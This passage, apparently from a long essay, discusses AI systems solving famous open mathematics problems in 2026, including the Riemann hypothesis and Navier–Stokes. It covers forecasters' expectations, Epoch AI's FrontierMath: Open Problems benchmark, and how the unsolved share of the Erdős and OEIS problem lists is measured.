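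Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without following its steps, so the hindsight argument doesn't apply to it yet. It is also too early to measure the proof in hints, although Alpöge's note contains a few. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the note at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which each solution is a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root 50 times over, there are at most 20 solutions.

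Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. The new proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from modern number theory, with each lift replacing one repeat. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

That gives us four possible hints: look for a proof, imitate Stepanov, replace repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, and make the chain √*X* long. But nobody has shown that an expert could reconstruct the proof from these hints. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove them. For now, we have no good reason to conclude that the problem is easy or that the proof is deep.

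We can still learn something about ability from what people thought of the problem beforehand, because that doesn't depend on how the solution looks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to suit AI, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was the one people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. This deals with part of the selection problem, but Alpöge didn't pick the hypothesis at random. His timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends with the proof 41 days later, so he may have had unusually good reason to think the problem was within reach.

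The result also depended partly on human ability. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months. Alpöge himself gives Claude more of the credit. He says he found the right setting by combining two ideas, and then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows that a talented number theorist with Claude could do what the whole profession had not, but it is unclear how much Claude could have done alone.

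Mathematicians have accepted proofs before that nobody had read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. Gamburd therefore distinguishes proofs that people haven't read from proofs that they can't read. As far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read all 166 pages of OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, but presumably somebody could. He expects AI to produce unreadable proofs before long, because developers reward models when a proof checker accepts a proof, however obscure it is. There is some reason to doubt this, since AI also made the Riemann proof far shorter within days. But a shorter proof isn't always clearer, and the same team's "readable" edition is about four times as long as its compact one.

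Even reading all 166 pages might not help much. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. Someone who read the written proof would therefore be following an argument that Lean had not checked.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Klainerman (2026) uses a historical example to distinguish a proof from an explanation. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, in terms of the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, but mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI's results so far don't show that it can invent concepts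 as Galois did.

Gamburd describes a test for this ability that the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed. An AI with no outside data or theory is asked to settle a conjecture that Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916 about the size of certain whole numbers. Pierre Deligne proved it in 1974 with theories that didn't exist when Ramanujan stated it. Sarnak predicts that AI will fail. We can't judge from the Riemann proof whether he is right, because it appears to rely on many of the theories that number theorists have built over the past fifty years.

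We also have a better chance to test the hindsight argument itself. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The proof about the Euler equations was already readable, the one about Navier–Stokes without an outside force still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. If experts rated the difficulty of each problem now and again after a good explanation appeared, we could see how far their ratings fell. Although they already know that AI solved all three, they don't yet know how the Riemann proof works.

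### "Last week's news"

Results can also come to seem mundane because there are so many of them. Aaronson's blog shows this happening in less than three weeks. On 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he wrote that a start-up had used one of Anthropic's internal models to prove a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Some graduate students had organised their whole research around the conjecture. Aaronson said he felt satisfied, awestruck, disappointed that people hadn't got there first, and "fatigued by the endless wonders".

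On 19 November, someone at a dinner asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He woke up to the proof the next morning. When his nine-year-old son heard the news, he said he wasn't even surprised at this point.

Four days later, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) covered a proof that computing the permanent takes more than a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had regarded proving this as a warm-up for their most famous open problem. Anthropic released its proof, and OpenAI released another later that day.

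By 25 November, the Riemann proof felt to Aaronson like "last week's news". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he also mentioned a result by Yupan Liu about quantum computers that check claims by exchanging messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover. Liu showed, with AI's help, that two messages are as good as three or more. Aaronson thought this would have been one of the year's top results in his field as recently as 2025, but only days after it appeared, he had to remind himself that "it had even happened".

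Aaronson was giving each new result less attention, which is habituation, but he was also raising his estimate of what AI could do. In the same post he compared the new results to Galileo's first use of a telescope on the stars, and wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) One person's blog is thin evidence, but it suggests that people can get bored with individual solutions without underrating the system that produces them.

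A few days before the Riemann proof, Aaronson was discussing a water leak with his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz. When he told her that some of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months, she said they should still fix the leak.

Solving either problem would have changed little outside mathematics, whoever did it. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) noted that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work. A theorem about blow-ups would interest them but wouldn't transform their methods.

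### Deep Blue, twenty-nine years later

In his September statement, Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison describes well how the profession felt. In 1997, as in 2026, a machine succeeded at something people had treated as a mark of exceptional intelligence, and its makers had far more computing power than anyone else in the field.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov was weaker evidence of superhuman ability than people tend to remember. The score was 3½ to 2½, and if two players are equally good and draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. The thousands of games that followed, in which the gap kept growing, established that computers were better. Proving one famous theorem is like winning that match, and the equivalent of the later games would be an AI's record on a long series of problems, including its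 failures.

Mathematics also had no equivalent of the match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, who played each other under the same rules. OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on a problem that people had studied for decades, and they had the benefit of what those people had written. Nor can the contest usually be repeated on the same problem, as it can in chess, because the problem is no longer open once someone solves it. Tao had warned in September that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances, because mathematicians often learn more from working towards a solution than from the answer.

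In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Strictly, solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for chess or Go. Mathematics can't be solved in a comparable sense, because Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every logical statement, whether it has a proof. So an AI could be much better than every mathematician and still leave endless problems open.

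### What the forecasters expected

People on the forecasting site Metaculus had been predicting for years when an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem.

| Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About November 2024 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem before July 2025? | 1% | No |
| About November 2024 | Will AI solve the next one? | 40% | Yes |
| About November 2024 | When will someone solve the next one? | October 2031 | September 2026 |
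| Early 2025 | When will AI solve one independently and publish it in a peer-reviewed journal? | December 2033 | OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | The 2040s | November 2026 |
| November 2026, just before the proof | The same question | 2035 | November 2026 |

Seventy-three people made the first forecast by answering *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by the users clearthis and Caracoa. The forecast was good, since AI took more than a year longer.

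Only 14 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Their median was December 2033, but they gave a 39% chance to a date before 2030. A few months before, the median had been October 2039, though with so few forecasters, a handful of new answers could have caused much of that change. The question also requires a peer-reviewed publication, which can take years, so the date Metaculus uses may be much later than September 2026.

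The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were off by much more, although they were more recent. In July 2026, after AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved into the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so its users probably expected a solution somewhat earlier. But even a week before the announcement, the forecast was 2035. These solutions may come to look ordinary, but they greatly surprised forecasters at the time.

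### "Shaken to its core"

Many mathematicians found these results remarkable. Sutherland called the Riemann proof "an historic moment". Alpöge described it as the loss of "a principal guiding light" but also as a dawn "of something far greater". Klainerman, who doubts that AI will replace mathematicians, wrote that its work on the Millennium problems had "shaken the mathematical community to its core". Within a week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration.

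Some mathematicians changed their working habits at once. Alessandro Masullo had spent more than a decade on a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without using AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft, a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

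*The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) describes the response on mathematicians' blogs in early October as generally positive and encouraging, even though everyone recognised that their daily work would change. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a unit distance counterexample, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to produce new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman considers such confident predictions irresponsible, particularly because they demoralise young mathematicians.

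P versus NP may now be the most famous open problem. Aaronson expects a proof soon, but his fellow computer scientist Lance Fortnow's advice to anyone waiting for AI to settle it is "don't hold your breath" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

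## FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that rates difficulty before the solution is known

Thomas Bloom happened to list the unit distance problem among the top ten Erdős problems shortly before an AI solved it, so there is a record of what an expert thought of it beforehand. Epoch AI had begun collecting such records deliberately in January 2026, in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Unlike the problems in the older FrontierMath tests, which the best models have almost completed, its problems were all unsolved when Epoch AI chose them.

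The pilot had 14 problems, and by the end of July Epoch AI had expanded the set to 50. Mathematicians propose problems from their own research that they would like to see solved. An editorial board reviews the proposals and rejects those that aren't important enough. Its three members are the mathematicians Bloom, Daniel Litt, and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis.

### How the benchmark works

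Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes four tiers of significance:

- **Moderately interesting.** The problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has some connection to broader questions.
- **Solid result.** A strong researcher in the area would be happy to solve problems like this in a typical paper, but few people outside the subfield would notice.
- **Major advance.** A typical number theorist, say, would make time to understand at least the outline of a solution in number theory.
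- **Breakthrough.** A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it, and it might be one of the year's best results.

The tiers rate how much a solution would matter, not how hard it is to find. To rate difficulty, each contributor estimates how many mathematicians have seriously tried the problem and how long the person best placed to solve it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. In the pilot, these estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 mathematicians and from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors warned that their guesses about time might be no better than noise.

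Each problem comes with a verifier, so Epoch AI can check an answer without asking experts to read a proof. One problem, for example, concerns Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. The rows ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+ make one of order 4. In 1893, Jacques Hadamard conjectured that such a grid exists for every multiple of 4. According to *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668* (Eliahou, 2025), the smallest undecided case had been 668 since 2005.

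There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try. But a proposed grid has only 222,778 pairs of rows, and a computer can confirm within seconds that the two rows in every pair agree in exactly 334 columns. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge posted such a grid online, crediting two colleagues and Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes checking it on a phone.

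Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the AI has to submit an algorithm. The verifier runs it on numbers for which nobody knows a construction and a brute-force search would take too long. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof.

In January Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers, but on the real problems they tended either to keep running numerical searches or to identify the problem as open and stop working on it. By July the standard test allowed four runs per problem, with web search, code execution, and up to a million tokens of output per run.

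### Why write the rating down first?

Epoch AI called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". Scientists preregister an experiment by publishing, before they run it, how they will judge the outcome. The benchmark's ratings are likewise written down before the solution appears and stay the same afterward. If a specialist recorded in January that several people had failed to solve a problem, it is hard to claim in March, once it has been solved, that everybody knew it was easy.

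Epoch AI also listed in advance the circumstances in which it might give an AI less credit, such as when an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution or a company used a month of supercomputer time on a search. It said it would not reduce credit for adapting known results in new ways, because much of mathematical research consists of this. Under that rule, the unit distance disproof would have earned full credit.

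In an interview with Epoch AI that month, Litt supported asking mathematicians to commit beforehand to calling a problem hard. He also suggested asking afterwards whether he would be excited about the proof if a person had written it. This guards against holding AI to a special standard, though mathematicians downgrade their own work too. Litt and Aaron Landesman had recently solved a 40-year-old problem, and didn't publish the solution in the *Annals* because, once they had it, it wasn't that interesting.

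Rating problems in advance avoids hindsight bias, but the problems an AI solves are still more likely than the rest to be ones the experts overrated. Suppose experts rate 20 problems as hard and are wrong about four of them. If an AI has a 5% chance of solving each of the 16 hard problems and a 50% chance of solving each of the four overrated ones, it will solve an average of 0.8 hard problems and two overrated ones. About 70% of the problems it solves will then be overrated, even though only 20% of the list is.

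So people can correctly conclude, after each solution, that the problem was easier than it seemed, and still learn little about how accurate the ratings were. The total number solved is more informative, because an AI that solved 15 of these 20 problems must have solved at least 11 that were truly hard.

### The first solution

Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte contributed the first problem in the benchmark that AI solved. It comes from a 2019 paper by Brian and Paul Larson, who couldn't solve it then or in several later attempts. It is about hypergraphs, which are collections of points and groups of those points, but we can describe it with people and clubs.

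Everyone belongs to at least one club. We choose some of the clubs and count the people who belong to exactly one of those chosen. The aim is to include as many people as possible while keeping this count at or below *n* for every choice of clubs. When *n* is 2, we can include three people by putting Ann and Ben in one club and Ben and Cat in another. Choosing either club gives a count of two. Choosing both also gives two, because Ben belongs to both and isn't counted.

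Brian and Larson's recipe fits 8 people when *n* is 4 and 43 when *n* is 15. The challenge was to write a program that beats the recipe by a constant factor, starting no later than *n* = 15. The goal of a smaller version was to arrange 66 people in at most 20 clubs, with a count that never goes above 20. Twenty clubs allow about a million choices, so a computer can easily check a proposed arrangement, but nobody had found one that worked.

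An archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* has Brian's ratings. The table compares them with those for M23, a problem from a higher tier.

| | Hypergraphs | M23 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Moderately interesting | Major advance |
| Mathematicians highly familiar with it | About 10 | About 100 |
| Serious attempts | 5–10 mathematicians | 5–10 mathematicians |
| Time for an expert to solve it | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
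| Likely place of publication | Standard specialty journal | Strong specialty journal |
| Chance that it is solvable as stated | 95–99% | 95–99% |

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He had already wondered whether the model's approach might work, but "it seemed hard to work out". In Gowers's terms, he had the main hint but lacked the time or the technique to turn it into a proof.

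The solution was also better than the problem required. It closes the gap to an upper bound that Brian and Larson had already proved, so the two results together give the exact rate at which the maximum number of people grows. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* contains a computer-checked version of the new result. Brian planned to write up the result for publication. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, this matched his forecast that a solution would be publishable in a standard specialty journal.

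Epoch AI's own tests make it unlikely that the model succeeded only because Barreto and Price kept prompting it until something worked. One reader of that announcement had suggested this, comparing the model to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people. Epoch AI gave several models the problem in a standard set-up, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three other models, including the earlier GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed all four times.

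Erik Hoel had wanted a comparison like this for the unit distance problem. If all six models had been equally able, there would have been about a 2% chance that all five successes came from the first three. That suggests a real difference between the two groups, but its size is uncertain. A model that solves the problem in a quarter of its runs would still fail four times in a row about a third of the time.

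On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it was not significant enough. Epoch AI said this would have been true whatever the solution looked like. The problem's age gives that claim some support, since it dates from 2019 and the lowest tier requires problems to be at least ten years old. But Epoch AI published this definition of the tier with the expanded benchmark, months after the model solved the problem.

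In March, Epoch AI had already removed another problem that AI had solved, on the grounds that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. The change log on the benchmark page lists no other removals for lack of significance, so AI had solved both problems removed for this reason. We would expect this if the hindsight argument is right, but also if a solution simply makes people look at a problem more carefully, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. At least the original rating is still on record, so anyone can see that it changed.

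### Solutions in higher tiers

The M23 problem is part of an old question about the symmetries of equations. A polynomial of degree 23 has 23 roots, and its Galois group consists of the rearrangements of those roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For most polynomials of this degree, the group contains all 23! (about 26 billion trillion) rearrangements, but M23 contains only 10,200,960. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* required a polynomial whose Galois group is M23 and whose coefficients have fewer than 100 digits.

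M23 is one of 26 exceptional groups called the sporadic groups. Between 1984 and 1989 researchers found suitable polynomials for the other 25, but M23 "resisted every attempt for nearly four decades", as Jackson (2026) puts it in *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q*. Yet under the rating, the best-placed expert had an even chance of solving it within a year. Both can be true if nobody had worked on it full time. Litt said in January that it was probably hard but that a "Manhattan project" would solve it, because the problem mostly lacked attention.

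In August, Huang, Jackson and four colleagues produced the polynomial in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*. They used AI, but one of them said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the problem as solved by humans, because its rule was to credit AI only if AI had unambiguously supplied the core ideas. A day later it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix.

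By September, Epoch AI had seen people closely direct AI to solve several problems that they probably would not have solved without it. Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", applied it to several earlier solutions, and suggested counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that needs a yes-or-no label. For anyone who follows that suggestion, the relabeling alone increased the number of AI solutions.

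AI has now helped solve problems in at least three of the four tiers. Besides the hypergraph problem and M23, it helped solve a problem in the "solid result" tier in July, when David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, found an explicit description of the 2-adic absolute Galois group. Mathematicians had wanted one for more than forty years. David Roe, who proposed the problem and worked with Turturean on the full proof, had suggested beforehand that the problem was hard mainly because the answer would probably be messy.

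Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage for each model. It retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the answer. Models released at different times therefore face different lists. Epoch AI hopes the benchmark will provide "something of a 'denominator'", but the list shows only how many problems there were to solve, not how many attempts people made. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June. OpenAI, the only buyer of access to the verifiers as of September, must report any success to Epoch AI, but the published terms don't require it to report failures.

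The tiers are also a poor guide to which problems will be solved first. In late November, three months after the team had solved M23, Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* still listed a moderately interesting problem as unsolved. A "book" is a set of triangles that share one edge, like pages along a spine. The aim is to colour the connections between 4*n* − 2 points red or blue without making a red book of *n* − 1 pages or a blue book of *n* pages. People had done this for every *n* up to 21 and for one infinite family of larger values.

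In Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs*, the contributor judged that a specialist could probably reach about *n* = 30 with days or weeks of computing, but that a construction for every *n* had "eluded several researchers". By May, Turturean's AI system had covered every case up to 56, and other systems later found further infinite families, but nobody had a general construction. This assessment has held up well, probably because the contributor explained what was missing instead of giving only a grade.

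### Where the editors disagree

Romik considers a problem's open status "a strong, honest signal" of its difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* he writes that any success by an AI would be credible evidence that it can reason as well as professional mathematicians, and possibly better. Litt is less sure. He said in January that mathematicians are so specialised that nearly all problems get too little attention, and that for some problems only about ten people know what the words mean. The benchmark requires that its problems have been seriously attempted, which makes Romik's view more plausible for this list than for open problems in general. But only five or ten people have tried either the hypergraph problem or M23, so I think Litt's doubt still applies.

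Bloom writes that he may have to adjust the difficulty of some of these problems with hindsight, "if not officially, then at least in my view", because mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until someone found a surprisingly simple proof. He is more interested in whether AI can invent new techniques. He compares mathematical knowledge to pins in a board with a rubber band stretched around them, enclosing the pins and the gaps between them. In his view, AI has so far been filling gaps, often creatively, by connecting ideas that specialists in different areas already had, whereas new techniques would push the band outwards.

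It may be hard to separate new methods from known ones. Litt pointed out that a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together in some way, so there is a continuum between using known methods and creating new ones. He suggested waiting five years and counting the new results that use the idea. Bloom would ask whether a method goes on to solve other problems or changes how people understand an area, which can take decades to become clear. A difficulty rating made in advance can't replace these tests, because it describes the problem and not the method that will solve it.

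Litt also expects to learn about AI's abilities mainly in retrospect. Several of the problems require a new record, such as an elliptic curve of higher rank than any known. A verifier can confirm the record, but someone still has to find out whether the model had a new idea or just used more computing power. Nechita complained, for example, that the Hadamard matrix, a giant grid of signs, reveals "almost nothing" about how anybody found it.

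Some of the problems may have no solution, so Litt warns that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of them, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable as stated. On a list of 50, the highest possible score could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 45. A system that had solved 30 might have solved every solvable problem or only two-thirds of them.

Contributors' confidence doesn't narrow this down much. When a mathematician is 80% sure that some object exists, Litt considers the opinion only slightly better than chance. He said that most number theorists used to believe that the ranks of elliptic curves have no upper limit, and now perhaps most believe there is one. "Never" may be too strong, though, because someone could prove that a missing object doesn't exist, and Epoch AI would credit AI if the proof was mainly its work. An object that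 exists but is too big for the verifier would still be a problem.

Even solving every problem in the benchmark would not convince Bloom or Romik that AI was superhuman at mathematics as a whole. Bloom says it would put AI at or beyond the research frontier in many areas, but only for a certain type of question. Romik notes that the benchmark covers a small part of mathematics and doesn't try to test every kind of reasoning mathematicians use. He also predicted that, for at least the next year, AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The Riemann hypothesis result in November contradicted both parts of this prediction.

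### Problems with checkable answers

Most of these reservations come from the requirement that a program be able to check the answer. Often a program can check only one of the two ways to settle a question, because it can test a single object but not a claim about infinitely many objects.

Romik uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example. To disprove it, an AI would only have to give the location of one non-trivial zero off the critical line, which a program could check. A disproof would therefore have met the benchmark's conditions, but the proof that Alpöge and Claude found would not have. Epoch AI left the problem out. If the hypothesis was true, as most mathematicians believed, no AI could have found a counterexample, however able it was.

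Epoch AI does include such problems when opinion is more divided. One asks for an object that would disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that any shape that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere is also a sphere in a stricter sense. If the conjecture is true, an AI could earn credit only by proving it and convincing mathematicians that the proof is correct.

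The requirement also led Epoch AI to drop one of the benchmark's most ambitious problems in July, because the verifier couldn't identify correct solutions reliably enough. The problem, from the pilot's breakthrough tier, was to find an algorithm that recognises knots that come undone if the rope is allowed to pass through itself once.

Results outside the benchmark suggest that AI is not unusually good at the kind of problem a program can check, although Epoch AI worried from the start that it might be. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) covers the 300 open problems that mathematicians write about most. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the solutions AI has found, compared with a quarter of those people found over the past decade. So the benchmark may not overstate AI's ability much, but it leaves out a large part of what AI can now do.

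Epoch AI accepts any proof written in Lean for the Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It decided against this for Open Problems because it wanted to test mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs, and because Lean's library was missing the foundations of many subfields. Bloom saw the two kinds of benchmark as complementary because, in many areas, formalising an argument had been much harder than thinking of it. That difference probably matters much less for the strongest systems now that Claude has written out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean.

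## Fixed lists of problems: measuring what fraction remains unsolved

The fraction of open problems that remain unsolved depends on which problems we count and when, so measuring it requires a list and a date. The unsolved fraction is the number of problems on the list that nobody had solved by that date, divided by the length of the list. To measure a single AI system, we also have to set a budget. The system's unsolved fraction is the share of the list that it fails to solve within that budget.

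Suppose people and machines have together solved 40 of the 100 problems on a list by 1 December, leaving 60% unsolved. If one system solves 10 of the 100 with a budget of $100 per problem, it leaves 90% unsolved. With $1,000 per problem, it might leave 85% unsolved. Any of these three figures could appear in a headline as the unsolved fraction.

### Bloom's Erdős list

The best-known list is Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI counted 1,217 problems in it, of which 652 (53.6%) were unsolved, but that percentage mixes several things together.

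A problem can be reclassified as solved because someone finds an existing proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because people had rediscovered a proof that was years old. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, who later helped get the hypergraph solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, announced that an AI had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Google DeepMind's run through 700 open problems produced four new solutions and found forgotten solutions to nine others. A problem listed as open on Bloom's website may therefore already have a solution that nobody there knows about.

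The count of solved problems also combines human and AI work, and AI has changed how hard people try to solve the rest. Noga Alon estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he has stopped working on them: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." If others do the same, a problem that is still open in 2027 will be weaker evidence of human limits than one that was still open in 2020.

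The fraction unsolved also gives easy and hard problems equal weight. Adamczewski and Bloom recall that Bloom has criticised using his own list as a benchmark, partly for this reason.

"Open" needs a definition because some problems have labels such as "falsifiable", for a conjecture that a single finite counterexample could refute, or "independent", for one that the usual axioms can't settle. Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out this difficulty to people translating the problems into Lean, in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*. The website's colour coding groups falsifiable problems with open ones.

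The list also keeps growing. Bloom started it in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has tracked the list's database since September 2025. By 17 October 2026, the number of resolved problems had risen by 224 and the list had grown by 229 problems. The number of unresolved problems therefore rose from 640 to 645, even though the unresolved fraction fell from 64.5% to 52.8%.

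Part of that fall came from adding problems that were already solved when they joined the database. According to the monthly figures, there were 54 of these, and adding them to the original 992 would by itself have lowered the unsolved fraction to 61.2%. New entries that were still open raised it again. If Bloom had frozen the list in September 2025, up to about 171 of the 640 unsolved problems would have been resolved by October 2026, and the fraction could have fallen to about 47%.

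The database can also be out of date. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the company's mass release of proofs. Eleven days later, Willems still counted 645 unresolved problems, and the database showed no status changes that month.

### Running AI on a whole list

In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Several groups have tried to correct this by running AI systems on every problem on a list and reporting all the results.

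*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system. Copies of Gemini write Lean proofs with gaps, a specialised prover tries to fill the gaps, and the system keeps developing the most promising drafts. The team ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that an open-source library then had in Lean, and stopped after 3,000 rounds of work on each. It solved nine, or 2.5%.

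Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to only seven numbered problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Two others are still open, since the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

Translating the problems into Lean also caused trouble. Problem 125 is whether the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 make up a positive share of all whole numbers. That share may keep rising and falling as we count higher, so "share" can be defined in more than one way. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for a reading that the mathematicians then decided was not the intended one. They changed the statement to refer to the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, and the system proved that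 this level is zero.

The same team ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their known or suspected properties. It proved 44 of them, or 9%. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) then tested general-purpose models with a few simple tools on the same list. With a budget of up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%. The average successful attempt cost about $10 in both studies. Because both used the same list, the improvement is easy to see, with the best system's unsolved fraction falling from 91% to 70%.

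Much of the list was probably easy. The Google DeepMind team had asked Gemini to choose conjectures that were interesting but "not famous open problems". One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. Almost half concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries have no links or references.

Each tenfold increase in spending raised the solve rate by only about ten percentage points. The best result was 44%, for Claude Fable 5 with up to $200 per conjecture on a random sample of 100. If the trend continued to 100%, solving every conjecture would take about $80 million per conjecture. The trend is unlikely to hold that far, but because the solve rate depends on spending, an unsolved fraction means little unless the budget is reported with it.

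FrontierMath Erdős is a much harder list. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems because they seemed difficult and interesting, and because a human solution to any of them would be worth publishing in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof.

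*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 open problems from research papers, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. It allowed up to 12 hours per problem, and four AI models, rather than Lean, judged each answer.

| List | Limit per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | 3,000 rounds | AlphaProof Nexus 2.5% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 30%, GPT-5.5 26%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 22% |
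| Random 100 of the OEIS conjectures | $200 | Claude Fable 5 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 29% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | $300 and 72 hours | GPT-6 Astra 3%; Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0% |
| OpenProblemBench, 82 problems | 12 hours | GPT-6 Astra 14.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.0%, Qwen3.8-Max 6.7%, Kimi-K3 6.1%, GLM-5.3 5.5%, GLM-5.3-Flash 3.7%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 2.4% |

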